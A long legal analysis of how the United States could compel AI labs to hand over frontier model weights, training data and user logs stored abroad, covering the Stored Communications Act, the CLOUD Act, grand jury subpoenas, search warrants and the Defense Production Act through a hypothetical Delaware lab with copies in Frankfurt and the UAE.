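# Government compelled access to frontier AI model weights held abroad

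## Weights, training data and logs: who holds them and which state can reach them

Government compelled access to a frontier AI model is access that a company must give a state under threat of legal penalty. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. The few companies that build them, usually called labs, run them in many countries, often on computers they don't own. A government may therefore want files that are stored in another state, or that are controlled by a company that answers to another state. These files are the model's weights, its training data and the logs of what people have done with it.

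As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have forced a company to produce a frontier model's weights from servers abroad. Much of the analysis of weights therefore relies on analogies to the many court rulings on emails, bank records and other business files held in foreign countries. Some of it relies on the several kinds of orders that governments have threatened to impose on AI labs but did not. Logs differ from weights because police already request them routinely.

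### What the files are and what a recipient can do with them

A frontier AI model passes data through layers of connected nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The weights and the code to run them are enough to use or alter the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what that code covers: the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the model's architecture, and software that runs the model on any input. An order that names only the weights could therefore leave a government unable to run the model.

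The size of that file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up about 1 terabyte. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up about 2 terabytes. For Kimi K3, whose weights anyone may download, Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format, which works out at 1.4 terabytes. The version that NVIDIA (2026) repackaged for its own chips is a download of about 1.6 terabytes, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and some parts of the model keep more bits per number. The leading US labs do not publish parameter counts for their closed models, but even one ten times the size of K3 would fit in a small box of drives.

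A state could also run the model without a national computing programme. NVIDIA tested its version of K3 on eight chips. The older Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters at 8 bits, needs a cluster of 16 chips of an earlier generation, according to *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a popular program for serving models. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, but a ministry doesn't need to do that to test or adapt a model.

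Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model without the lab monitoring its use. They can also undo the lab's safety training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the weights are the product of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering, and a rival who obtains them can skip the research. The lab also cannot take a copy back. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this point about publicly released weights, but something similar holds for a copy in a government's hands, since the lab would have to trust the government's word that it had deleted the file.

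Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, distinguish a model's weights from "algorithmic insights", the know-how behind the model, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A state that takes the weights gets the existing model but would still need that know-how to build the next one.

Training data are the text, images and other examples from which the model learned. A recipient cannot run them, but with the chips and the know-how it could train its own model on them. It could also search them for copyrighted works, personal details and dangerous material that the lab should have filtered out. Labs guard training data closely, sometimes more closely than the weights. NVIDIA's page for K3, for example, lists the size of the training data as undisclosed, although the weights are public. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, sued over a California law that requires only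 high-level disclosures about training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused in March 2026 to block the law temporarily, because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secret. That ruling is on appeal. A lab ordered to hand over the data themselves would have a much stronger version of xAI's argument.

Logs are stored records of users' prompts, the model's answers and account activity. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) also includes the inferences that a company draws about its users. It is an account of a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, academics and civil-society groups concerned with privacy and free expression. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, may also have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login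 credentials. A state can get only what the company has kept, and can use it against a person only if the company can link it to that person. Police sometimes start with the prompts and try to identify the user. In a US child-safety case that Abdalla describes, an anonymous user shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer, which the government then used to seek the user's identity.

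Government demand for logs is growing fast. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 57 requests for non-content data, such as account details, and 13 for content, meaning what users and the model wrote. The report for the second half of 2025 lists 224 and 75, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 for January to June 2026. The Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment* notes documented police demands for chatbot logs in the United States and Britain and predicts them elsewhere.

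### Four demands that are easy to confuse

States want weights, training data and logs for different reasons. Prosecutors want evidence, which nearly always means logs. Safety agencies want to know what a model can do before it is released to the public. Armed forces want to use the model, and governments worried about a rival want to keep the rival from having it. None of these aims, except perhaps the military one, clearly requires a copy of the weights, so it is important to examine exactly what a state is demanding. LawAI, a legal research institute, made the same point about a US threat to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on directing industry for national defence, against the AI lab Anthropic. It said that what the law permits depends entirely on what the government is asking the company to do.

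The most far-reaching demand is for a copy of the weights, because once the company delivers it, the state can run and change the model without asking again.

When a government demands inspection, officials or outside experts test the model or examine records of how the lab built it, without moving or copying the weights. This is enough for most safety testing. Such review is formally voluntary in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. But *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing Meta to submit its models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for such reviews, after OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to do so.

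A state can also demand access to the model as a service, in which case the lab keeps running it and officials send prompts as any customer would. Disputes over this kind of demand are usually about terms of use. The Pentagon, for example, wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not accept fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. The location of the weights hardly matters here, because the lab can answer prompts from any data centre.

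However, access to a model as a service can be enough to copy some of its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report* cites work that fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A state that used a service heavily could do the same, whether or not its contract allowed it. So could a state that obtained enough logs, because logs contain the model's answers. The result would be a weaker imitation, not the equivalent of having the weights.

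The last demand is to stop serving someone, which doesn't require the company to hand anything over. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, by HSF Kramer's account, gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell its US users from the rest, so it switched the models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode shows that the US government can cut off access very quickly. It is sometimes also taken as proof that the government can obtain a lab's weights whenever it wants, but that would require a different legal power and delivery of the weights.

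In practice, officials use one demand to press for compliance with another. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that a senior defence official proposed using export controls, which are a way to stop service, against labs that do not cooperate with the government in other ways.

### Who holds the files

Lab A is a hypothetical Delaware corporation. It keeps one copy of its weights in Frankfurt, on servers rented from a US cloud company, and another in the United Arab Emirates, in a data centre run by a local firm. The example assumes there is no copy in the United States, because a US agency would otherwise ask for that one. The home state is the state where a lab or cloud provider is incorporated or headquartered, which is the United States for both Lab A and its US cloud company. The host state is the state where the servers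 are located, which is Germany for one copy and the UAE for the other.

Labs spread their files for ordinary commercial reasons. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while models answer users from rented chips in shared data centres in many places. A foreign subsidiary may also be involved. Under a 2024 policy, since replaced, OpenAI served users in most of Europe through an Irish company under Irish law and separated requests to that company from requests to the US one. The holder of a given file may therefore be the lab, its cloud provider, a subsidiary or a local data-centre operator, and often more than one of them.

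Under US law, a person or company must produce a file that is in its possession, custody or control, meaning that it holds the file or has the power to obtain it. American courts disagree about what that power is. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to the file, and others ask whether it could obtain the file in practice. Lab A meets both tests for the Frankfurt copy because it owns the weights and can log in and download them. The cloud company has the physical disks, but if Lab A encrypted the files and kept the keys, the cloud company can hand over only encrypted data.

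It is harder to tell whether Lab A controls the UAE copy. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018) describes a Data Trust, in which a non-US firm manages a cloud as trustee for a US provider. Encryption and trust law then bring the data under the trustee's domestic law. If the UAE firm held the keys and had a contractual right to refuse Lab A, the lab might truthfully answer that it could not obtain the file. But a Data Trust protects customers' data from the provider, whereas these weights belong to Lab A and are probably its most valuable property. It would be strange for a lab to give up the power to retrieve them, and without a clause that does so, Lab A has control of both copies.

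### How an order reaches a file in another country

Lawyers separate a state's power to make rules, its power to try a case, and its power to enforce the outcome physically. The power to make rules reaches furthest. A state may regulate what happens on its territory, and it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Both the United States and Germany can therefore make rules that cover the Frankfurt copy. A court can try a case only if it has authority over the party, and a US court plainly has authority over Lab A. A state can physically enforce the outcome abroad only if the other state consents. German police with the right warrant can remove a disk from the Frankfurt data centre, but FBI agents would need Germany's consent.

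Governments send orders to companies because of the gap between these powers. If a US court orders Lab A to produce the file, an employee in the United States can log in to the Frankfurt server, copy the file and give it to the government there, without any official crossing a border. If Lab A refuses, the court can fine it or seize its US assets. In 2017, a federal court in Pennsylvania used similar reasoning about emails on Google's foreign servers, finding that any invasion of privacy would take place in the United States, when the emails were disclosed. Congress settled the point for warrants to providers like Google in the CLOUD Act of 2018.

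The same mechanism works for any state with legal power over a company that can access the file. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often states have that power. They collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operates each one. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share by value was 56%. Chinese companies had 5% of the total value. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. They still suggest that a data centre a country builds at home can be within a foreign government's legal reach.

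Richardson and colleagues stress that a jurisdictional hook is only a claim. Whether a government obtains the data depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. For example, the UAE could send officers into the local data centre, but without the encryption keys they might recover nothing usable. The United States could order Lab A to retrieve the same copy, but UAE law might make it a crime for the local firm to help.

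### Questions to ask of any demand

The order of these questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For instance, if Lab A has no way to obtain the UAE copy, there is little point in asking whether UAE law would forbid its export.

1. What does the state want? Weights, training data or logs, and does it want a copy, an inspection, a service, or an end to someone else's service?
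2. Who holds it? This includes anyone with the power to obtain the file, and whoever has the encryption keys.
3. Under which power does the state act? A statute on criminal evidence may cover logs and have nothing to do with weights.
4. By which route does the demand travel? It may go to the lab, to its cloud provider or to the government of the host state, or police may simply seize the machines.
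5. Which prohibition stands against it? The host state may forbid the transfer, and the home state's export controls may forbid it as well.
6. With what security would the company comply? For logs on one user this is a modest problem. For weights it may be the largest one, since each extra copy is another that someone can steal.

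## United States warrants and subpoenas for data held abroad

### The Microsoft case and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, federal investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft had about one million servers in some 100 data centres across 40 countries, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *United States v Microsoft Corp Gets a Supreme Court Hearing*. The emails were in Dublin because Microsoft stored each account near the country the user gave at sign-up, without checking it. Microsoft gave the government the account records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails from Ireland.

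The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 law on when providers may or must disclose data they hold for customers. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress provided otherwise. As Microsoft's *Brief in Opposition* pointed out, the government conceded that Congress had not meant the SCA to apply abroad, so the two sides argued about what counts as applying it abroad. The government argued that this was a domestic use of the law, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from a desk in the United States and hand them over there. Microsoft argued that the law was being applied abroad, because the relevant step was copying a customer's private emails in Dublin. In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed with Microsoft. It reasoned that the SCA is mainly about users' privacy,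 and that the invasion of privacy happens where the provider seizes the emails.

Judges elsewhere disagreed. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* collects a series of their rulings from the first half of 2017, including the Pennsylvania ruling on Google's foreign servers and others from Wisconsin, California and Washington, D.C. Schwartz points out that Google split files into pieces and moved them constantly between data centres, while Microsoft kept an account's emails in a particular region. Model weights are more like Microsoft's emails in this respect, since a lab chooses where to put each copy.

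The US Supreme Court took up the Microsoft case but never decided the merits. Congress passed the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018, and the government then obtained a new warrant to replace the one from 2013 (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*). In an unsigned three-page opinion, *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2018), the Court vacated the Second Circuit's ruling because no dispute remained. The foreign reach of an SCA warrant therefore depends entirely on the words that Congress added.

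### Section 2713, phrase by phrase

Section 2713 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) is a single sentence. It is much narrower than it is often described, as giving the US government access to anything a US company stores abroad.

- "A provider of electronic communication service or remote computing service". Only these businesses have a duty under the section. A carmaker that keeps design files on its own servers in Munich is neither.
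- "shall comply with the obligations of this chapter". This creates no new power to demand data. The government still needs whatever warrant, order or subpoena the rest of the SCA requires.
- "to preserve, backup, or disclose". The provider must keep or hand over data that exist. Nothing here obliges it to decrypt a file to which it has no key, or to help officials run a model.
- "the contents of a wire or electronic communication", plus any record "pertaining to a customer or subscriber". The material must be somebody's communication or information about a customer. A provider's own trade secrets are neither.
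- "within such provider's possession, custody, or control". This is the same test that courts apply to subpoenas, and it brings in their disagreement about what counts as control.
- "regardless of whether" the data are "located within or outside of the United States". This phrase reverses the result in the Microsoft case.

The customer's nationality makes no difference to the duty, although a provider can in narrow circumstances ask a court to cancel an order that would make it break foreign law. The duty applies to a provider of any nationality if a US court has authority over it. The findings that Congress attached to the Act refer to providers "subject to jurisdiction of the United States".

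### The two kinds of provider and the process for each kind of data

An electronic communication service lets its users send and receive messages, as an email or chat company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing, now called the cloud. The distinction made more sense in 1986, when different companies usually carried messages and processed payrolls. Today one company often provides both services, and courts look at what it was doing with the particular data.

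The U.S. Code sets a different minimum process for each kind of data.

| Data | Minimum process under the SCA |
| --- | --- |
| Contents of messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | Warrant |
| Older contents, and contents that a remote computing service holds for a customer | Warrant without notice to the customer, or a subpoena or court order with notice |
| Other records about a customer | Court order based on specific facts |
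| Name, address, session times, network address, payment details | Subpoena |

To get the court order in the table, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the data are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than a warrant requires. The table's second row is out of date in practice. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored emails regardless of their age, and the big providers have insisted on one since then.

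Any federal court with jurisdiction over the crime can issue an SCA warrant, wherever the provider is. An agency can require a provider to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, before a judge has reviewed the case. This may matter for AI companies because it stops a lab from deleting logs on its usual schedule while prosecutors prepare their application. Only US federal, state and local authorities can use these powers, and the SCA restricts what a US provider may give a foreign government.

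Judges can enforce SCA warrants quickly. When Twitter was late in complying with a warrant for Donald Trump's account in February 2023, a federal judge imposed a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. The company owed $350,000 after three days.

### Whether weights are a customer's communication

Suppose prosecutors seek the weights from the US cloud company that rents Lab A its Frankfurt servers. The company is a remote computing service and Lab A is its customer, so the question is whether the weights count as contents that the company holds for Lab A.

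The SCA's definition of an electronic communication covers almost any transfer of data over a wire. When Lab A uploads a file of weights to Frankfurt, the upload is probably a communication and the stored file is its contents, as with a photograph backed up to the cloud. Section 2703(b)(2) adds two conditions. The provider must hold the material on the customer's behalf, having received it electronically from the customer or created it by "computer processing of communications" that the customer sent. It must also hold the material "solely" to supply storage or processing, without permission to look at the contents for any other purpose.

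Weights that Lab A trained elsewhere and then uploaded easily meet the first condition. The phrase about computer processing, read literally, also describes weights trained on the rented chips well, since Lab A sends its code and data to the servers, which process them for weeks to produce the weights. Congress was thinking of firms that sent their records to a distant mainframe and got back a payroll, but the wording does not require the output to look like the input.

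A lawyer could still object that if Lab A's program collected web pages directly onto the Frankfurt servers, the training data came from thousands of websites. Lab A, the customer, sent only the program. A court could reply that the program is itself a communication and that running it counts as processing. That seems the better reading, but no known ruling settles the question.

The requirement that the provider hold the file solely for storage or processing is a bigger obstacle for some labs. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds. A cloud company that keeps a lab's weights to run its own paid service is arguably doing more than storing them for a customer, although this would depend on the contract. A data centre that serves a single lab raises a different problem, because a remote computing service must be open to the public.

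The government may still be able to obtain weights that the SCA doesn't cover. The SCA restricts disclosure as well as compelling it. If the weights are a customer's contents, prosecutors need a warrant to get them from the cloud company without telling Lab A. If they aren't, prosecutors can't use section 2713 but can try an ordinary subpoena, which needs no judge's approval and has long reached documents abroad. A lab's lawyers might therefore want to argue that the SCA does cover its weights.

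Section 2713 doesn't apply when the government demands the weights from Lab A itself. Lab A is probably a provider in its dealings with its own users, but its weights are neither users' messages nor records about users.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017), prosecutors who could seek data from either a cloud provider or its enterprise customer should by default start with the customer. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *DOJ seek data from the business enterprise not its cloud provider* (2018) quotes the rule, which applies "if practical" and if going to the enterprise won't compromise the investigation. An enterprise is any company, university, non-profit or government agency that pays a provider to store its data, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies*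 (2017). Microsoft welcomed the guidance and said the department had already worked this way for some time.

The guidance is advice to prosecutors and, as a note on LexBlog explains, does not change their legal authority to approach the cloud company. Lab A therefore could not defeat a warrant by showing that prosecutors had ignored the guidance. They would have a reason to ignore it if Lab A were the suspect and they feared that it would delete the files. In most other cases, going to the lab is also the practical choice, because the lab has the encryption keys.

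### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who hear evidence in secret and decide whether to charge someone with a crime. Prosecutors write its subpoenas, and a judge normally sees one only if the recipient objects. The rule on criminal subpoenas covers "data" as well as papers and objects, so it applies to a file of weights. Under a 1991 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. R. Enterprises*, a challenge on grounds of relevance fails if there is any reasonable possibility that the material will produce information relevant to the investigation. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its files would incriminate it, because only individuals have the privilege against self-incrimination.

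Two cases from the 1980s established how far such a subpoena reaches. A Florida grand jury investigating tax and drug offences subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records at its branches in the Bahamas, and later for records in the Cayman Islands and Antigua as well. The bank replied that local secrecy law forbade it to comply. A federal appeals court upheld the orders against the bank in 1982 and again in 1984, when the fine was $25,000 a day and reached $1.825 million. Although the Miami office didn't have the records, the bank had to produce them because it did business in Florida, which gave the court authority over it, and because it could obtain its own files.

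Marc Rich & Co. was a Swiss commodities trader with a subsidiary in New York but no US office of its own. A grand jury investigating tax evasion subpoenaed documents the company held in Switzerland. In 1983 the Second Circuit upheld a fine of $50,000 a day against the company for not producing them, holding that the test for producing documents is "control, not location". It also found that the New York court had authority over the Swiss company, because there was a reasonable probability that the company had conspired with its subsidiary to evade US taxes.

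These rulings fit Lab A closely, and as a Delaware company it could not raise Marc Rich's objection. The main difference is that a recipient could use the weights to compete with the lab, while the Bank of Nova Scotia's account statements would not have let anyone start a rival bank. A judge may cancel a subpoena that is "unreasonable or oppressive". The lab would have a serious argument that it is oppressive to make it hand over its most valuable asset, with the risk of theft that each new copy brings, when prosecutors could learn what they need by testing the model. That argument concerns the form of access, so it gives a court no reason to treat weights in Frankfurt differently from weights in Virginia.

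A grand jury subpoena is also a poor way to acquire a model for general use. Prosecutors must issue it to investigate a possible crime, and courts can quash one issued for another reason. Federal rules on grand jury secrecy limit what prosecutors may pass to other parts of the government, with an exception for foreign intelligence. Courts differ on how far those limits apply to business files that existed before the investigation.

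Civil regulators can also issue subpoenas, and they don't need to suspect a crime. Under a 1950 Supreme Court test, a court will enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the demand is specific enough and reasonably relevant to the inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI a long demand of this kind in 2023, mostly for documents and written answers about its models and data. A regulator investigating a model's behaviour could plausibly ask for the weights too, but it would face the same objection that a copy adds a lot of risk and little evidence.

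### Why a search warrant cannot simply acquire a model

Ordinary search warrants, which let officers enter a building and seize property, have a territorial limit that subpoenas lack. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a magistrate judge can generally authorise a search only for property within the judge's own district. The rule has exceptions for terrorism cases, US embassies and computers whose location a suspect has concealed by technical means, but none of them covers a known data centre in Frankfurt.

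Agents have occasionally taken data from computers abroad anyway. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and used them to download files from computers in Russia. A federal judge refused to exclude the evidence, partly because the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's property abroad. Russia responded by filing criminal charges against an FBI agent. The judge's reasoning would be little use against Lab A, a US company that could claim that protection for its own files.

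The more basic limit is that a warrant must relate to a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause, a standard the US Supreme Court restated in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location data. The judge must find a "fair probability" that the material is in the place to be searched and that it will help to catch or convict an offender. The warrant must also describe what officers may take, so that they can't go through everything a company owns.

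Some investigations could meet this standard for weights. If a rival accused Lab A of building its model from stolen weights, the best evidence might be a comparison of the two files. If a former employee sold a copy, the copy would be the proceeds of a crime. Prosecutors might also want the weights of a model that someone had altered to carry out fraud. In each case the file would be evidence of an offence. An official who wants the weights because the model is powerful or has military uses has no offence to describe to the judge. Showing that people have used the model to commit crimes would not help either, because the evidence of those crimes is in the logs, and a judge who took the particularity requirement seriously would ask why prosecutors also needed the weights.

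Even a valid warrant doesn't transfer ownership of what officers take. Under Rule 41, the owner can ask the court to order the property's return, and the court can attach conditions to protect it. This remedy is effective for a physical object but much weaker for a file that officials may already have copied.

### Logs

Logs are much easier to obtain than weights, and prosecutors already get them through SCA process. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a warrant directed to OpenAI in a case about websites that shared images of child sexual abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* repeats Forbes's description of it as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. This seems to be the child-safety case that Abdalla describes, although the undercover agent worked for Homeland Security Investigations, not the FBI.

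The investigators knew the sites' administrator only by an online name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the administrator had quoted some exchanges with ChatGPT to the agent. None were related to the crime, and one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met the character Q from Star Trek. The warrant identified the account by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's name, login details, network addresses and session history for April 2025, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet in response.

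Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because investigators start with the data and use it to identify a person. Pfefferkorn thinks this one was properly drawn, since the long and unusual replies could hardly have matched more than one account. She worries about later warrants, because if OpenAI can find the account that received a particular answer, it can presumably list every account that asked a particular question.

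The FBI's warrant to xAI was more conventional because the bureau already knew who its suspect was and wanted the prompts that this person had given to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The warrant is under seal, so the public can't see which statute it cites. The affidavit that a Homeland Security agent filed to obtain the OpenAI warrant is public and cites the SCA. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the government accepts that the SCA covers AI companies, though she concedes that the agent may just have copied the wording from an old email warrant.

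Pfefferkorn herself thinks that prompts and answers are both contents of communications, so the government needs a warrant to get them. She builds on the work of Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, who argue from the history of the 1986 Act that a communication doesn't need a second person, so a prompt to an AI service qualifies. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for over 20 years, and have often treated search queries as contents. A chatbot's answer conveys meaning as plainly as the prompt does.

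This is probably right, but the law isn't settled. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) reports that a panel of privacy lawyers agreed with the conclusion but warned that the SCA's old technical definitions might lead a court to the opposite one. A court could rely on cases from the early 2000s, in which federal judges held that companies such as the airline JetBlue did not become communication services just because customers sent them information through their websites. A prosecutor could say the same of a chatbot, which receives messages but doesn't carry them to anyone else. A court could also rely on section 2703(b)(2). Many chatbot companies reserve the right to train on consumers' conversations, and a company with that permission is not holding them solely for storage or processing. Business accounts, whose contracts usually rule out training, would be in a stronger position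 than free ones.

The Fourth Amendment may require a warrant even if the SCA doesn't. Until recently the government could argue that people give up their privacy in anything they hand to a company, a rule that courts developed in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. The Court's decision in *Chatrie* on 29 June 2026 weakens that argument considerably. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had ordered Google to identify phones near the scene. Six of the nine justices held that obtaining the location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and came from Google.

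Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, compared the data to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. She also rejected the idea that people share private information merely by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". A conversation with a chatbot seems to merit at least as much protection as a list of places visited, but the holding is about location data. Justice Alito complained in dissent that the majority had drawn no clear line, and asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Google searches. The Court also did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so there is no ruling on reverse warrants that would apply to prompts.

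For logs abroad, the SCA matters more than the Constitution. If it covers AI companies, section 2713 applies to a log in Frankfurt just as it does to one in Ohio. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States, so a German user of Lab A's chatbot probably can't rely on *Chatrie*. The SCA, by contrast, requires the same process for every customer. If a court decided that Lab A was not a provider, the German user would lose the SCA's warrant protection, and a subpoena to Lab A might be enough. Intelligence agencies can also obtain foreigners' data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which doesn't require a warrant for each person.

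Companies can limit what the government obtains through warrants by changing where they store data and how long they keep it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, warrants asking Google to identify phones near a crime scene rose from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A chatbot company could similarly keep less data or delete it sooner, provided it acts before a preservation request arrives.

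### Training data

Most of a frontier lab's training data consists of web pages, books, code and licensed collections. Legally these are the lab's own business files, so they are treated much the same as weights. The government cannot use the SCA to obtain them from the lab, but a subpoena reaches copies held abroad if the lab can retrieve them. Because the volume of data is so large, the lab can more easily object that a demand for all of it is oppressive.

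However, a link to a crime is easier to show for training data than for weights, because the data can include illegal material. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of web images that several companies had used to train image generators. Training data can also include pirated books or code stolen from a competitor. In such a case, a prosecutor could describe the relevant data precisely, as both a warrant and a reasonable subpoena require. The government would then receive only some of the files, which would not be enough to train a model.

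If the SCA protects a user's conversations as contents in a lab's logs, copying them into a training set shouldn't let the government obtain them with only a subpoena. A lab would have a good argument that the SCA still applies, at least while the text can be traced to an account. The argument weakens once the lab has removed names and mixed the text with billions of other documents.

Data that a business customer uploads to a lab to adapt a model for its own use fit section 2703(b)(2) very well, provided that the lab holds them only for that purpose. The adapted model may fit too, since the lab created it by processing the customer's data. The SCA may therefore protect a bank's customised version of Lab A's model while Lab A holds it, even though it doesn't protect the original.

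### Lab A's two copies

If a grand jury is investigating whether Lab A built its model from a rival's stolen weights, the simplest way to obtain the Frankfurt copy is to subpoena Lab A. The lab will argue about how prosecutors may examine the weights, not about where the server is.

If the prosecutors don't trust Lab A, they can ask the cloud company to preserve the file and then serve the company with an SCA warrant. Section 2713 covers data stored in Frankfurt, as long as the weights count as a customer's contents. If a court holds that they don't, the prosecutors might try a subpoena to the cloud company instead. Lab A could cite *Chatrie* and argue that a document on a rented server still belongs to the person who put it there. That ruling was about individuals and their phones, and a court might not extend it to a company. Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion, which treats data as property,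 would make it easier to extend. With either a warrant or a subpoena, the prosecutors may still need Lab A's encryption keys.

US authorities can compel Lab A to produce the UAE copy on the same terms, since Lab A kept the power to retrieve it. A demand served on the local firm is much less likely to succeed. Renting space to one Delaware customer probably doesn't give a US court authority over a company in Abu Dhabi, unless the company has other business in the United States or took part in the suspected crime, as the court thought Marc Rich had. The firm also may not be a provider under the SCA if the data centre serves only Lab A.

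If the weights had not been stolen, the grand jury would have no case to investigate and there would be no probable cause to show a judge. A government that wanted either copy for its own use would have to use some means other than criminal procedure.

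## United States defence, emergency and intelligence powers

The US government has several powers over companies that don't depend on a crime. Officials have threatened to use one of them, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, against an AI lab.

### What the Defense Production Act covers

Title VII of the DPA lets the government gather information by requiring reports, questioning people under oath, and inspecting a company's records and property where this helps it administer the Act. President Biden relied on this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which told developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their weights. The order did not require them to submit the weights themselves. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An official might use the inspection power to examine weights on a lab's own machines,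 but taking away a working copy goes well beyond gathering information.

Title I is much more coercive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the routine use of Title I from powers that courts have hardly examined:

- A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies use these orders regularly, including for software.
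- A compelled contract makes a company accept and carry out work that it would have refused.
- An allocation order controls how a company distributes its materials, services or facilities. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. For a large lab, the main deterrent is the possible imprisonment of its executives, since the fine is negligible.

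James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act since the Korean War. Title II of the original Act let the president requisition property for national defence and pay for it, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A lab ordered to hand over its weights under Title I could cite the expiry to argue that Congress no longer lets presidents take property under the Act.

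### Whether a copy of the weights is an existing product

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says most Title I disputes depend on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If it wants an existing product on different terms, it can rely on the DPA's broad language, which lets the president allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. If it wants a new product, it has to show that the DPA lets it force a company to make something the company doesn't already make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think the DPA does allow this. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly and did not do so.

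Rozenshtein applies this test to a model without its contractual limits and to a retrained model. He thinks the case of removing the limits is arguable on both sides, though the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. He thinks the retrained model looks much more like a new product. A demand for a copy of the weights doesn't clearly match either case.

The government would point out that the model weights already exist, so nobody would have to write or train anything, and that copying them might take a few hours. The Defense Production Act (DPA) also defines "materials" broadly enough to include products and some technical information.

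A closed lab would object that it sells the model's answers and has never sold the weights used to produce them. Forcing it to hand over the weights is different from forcing it to sell its usual product. The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders support the lab, because a company may normally reject an order for "an item not supplied". They also let it reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a closed lab has no regular terms for selling its weights.

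I think the lab has the better argument about priority orders, but not a decisive one.

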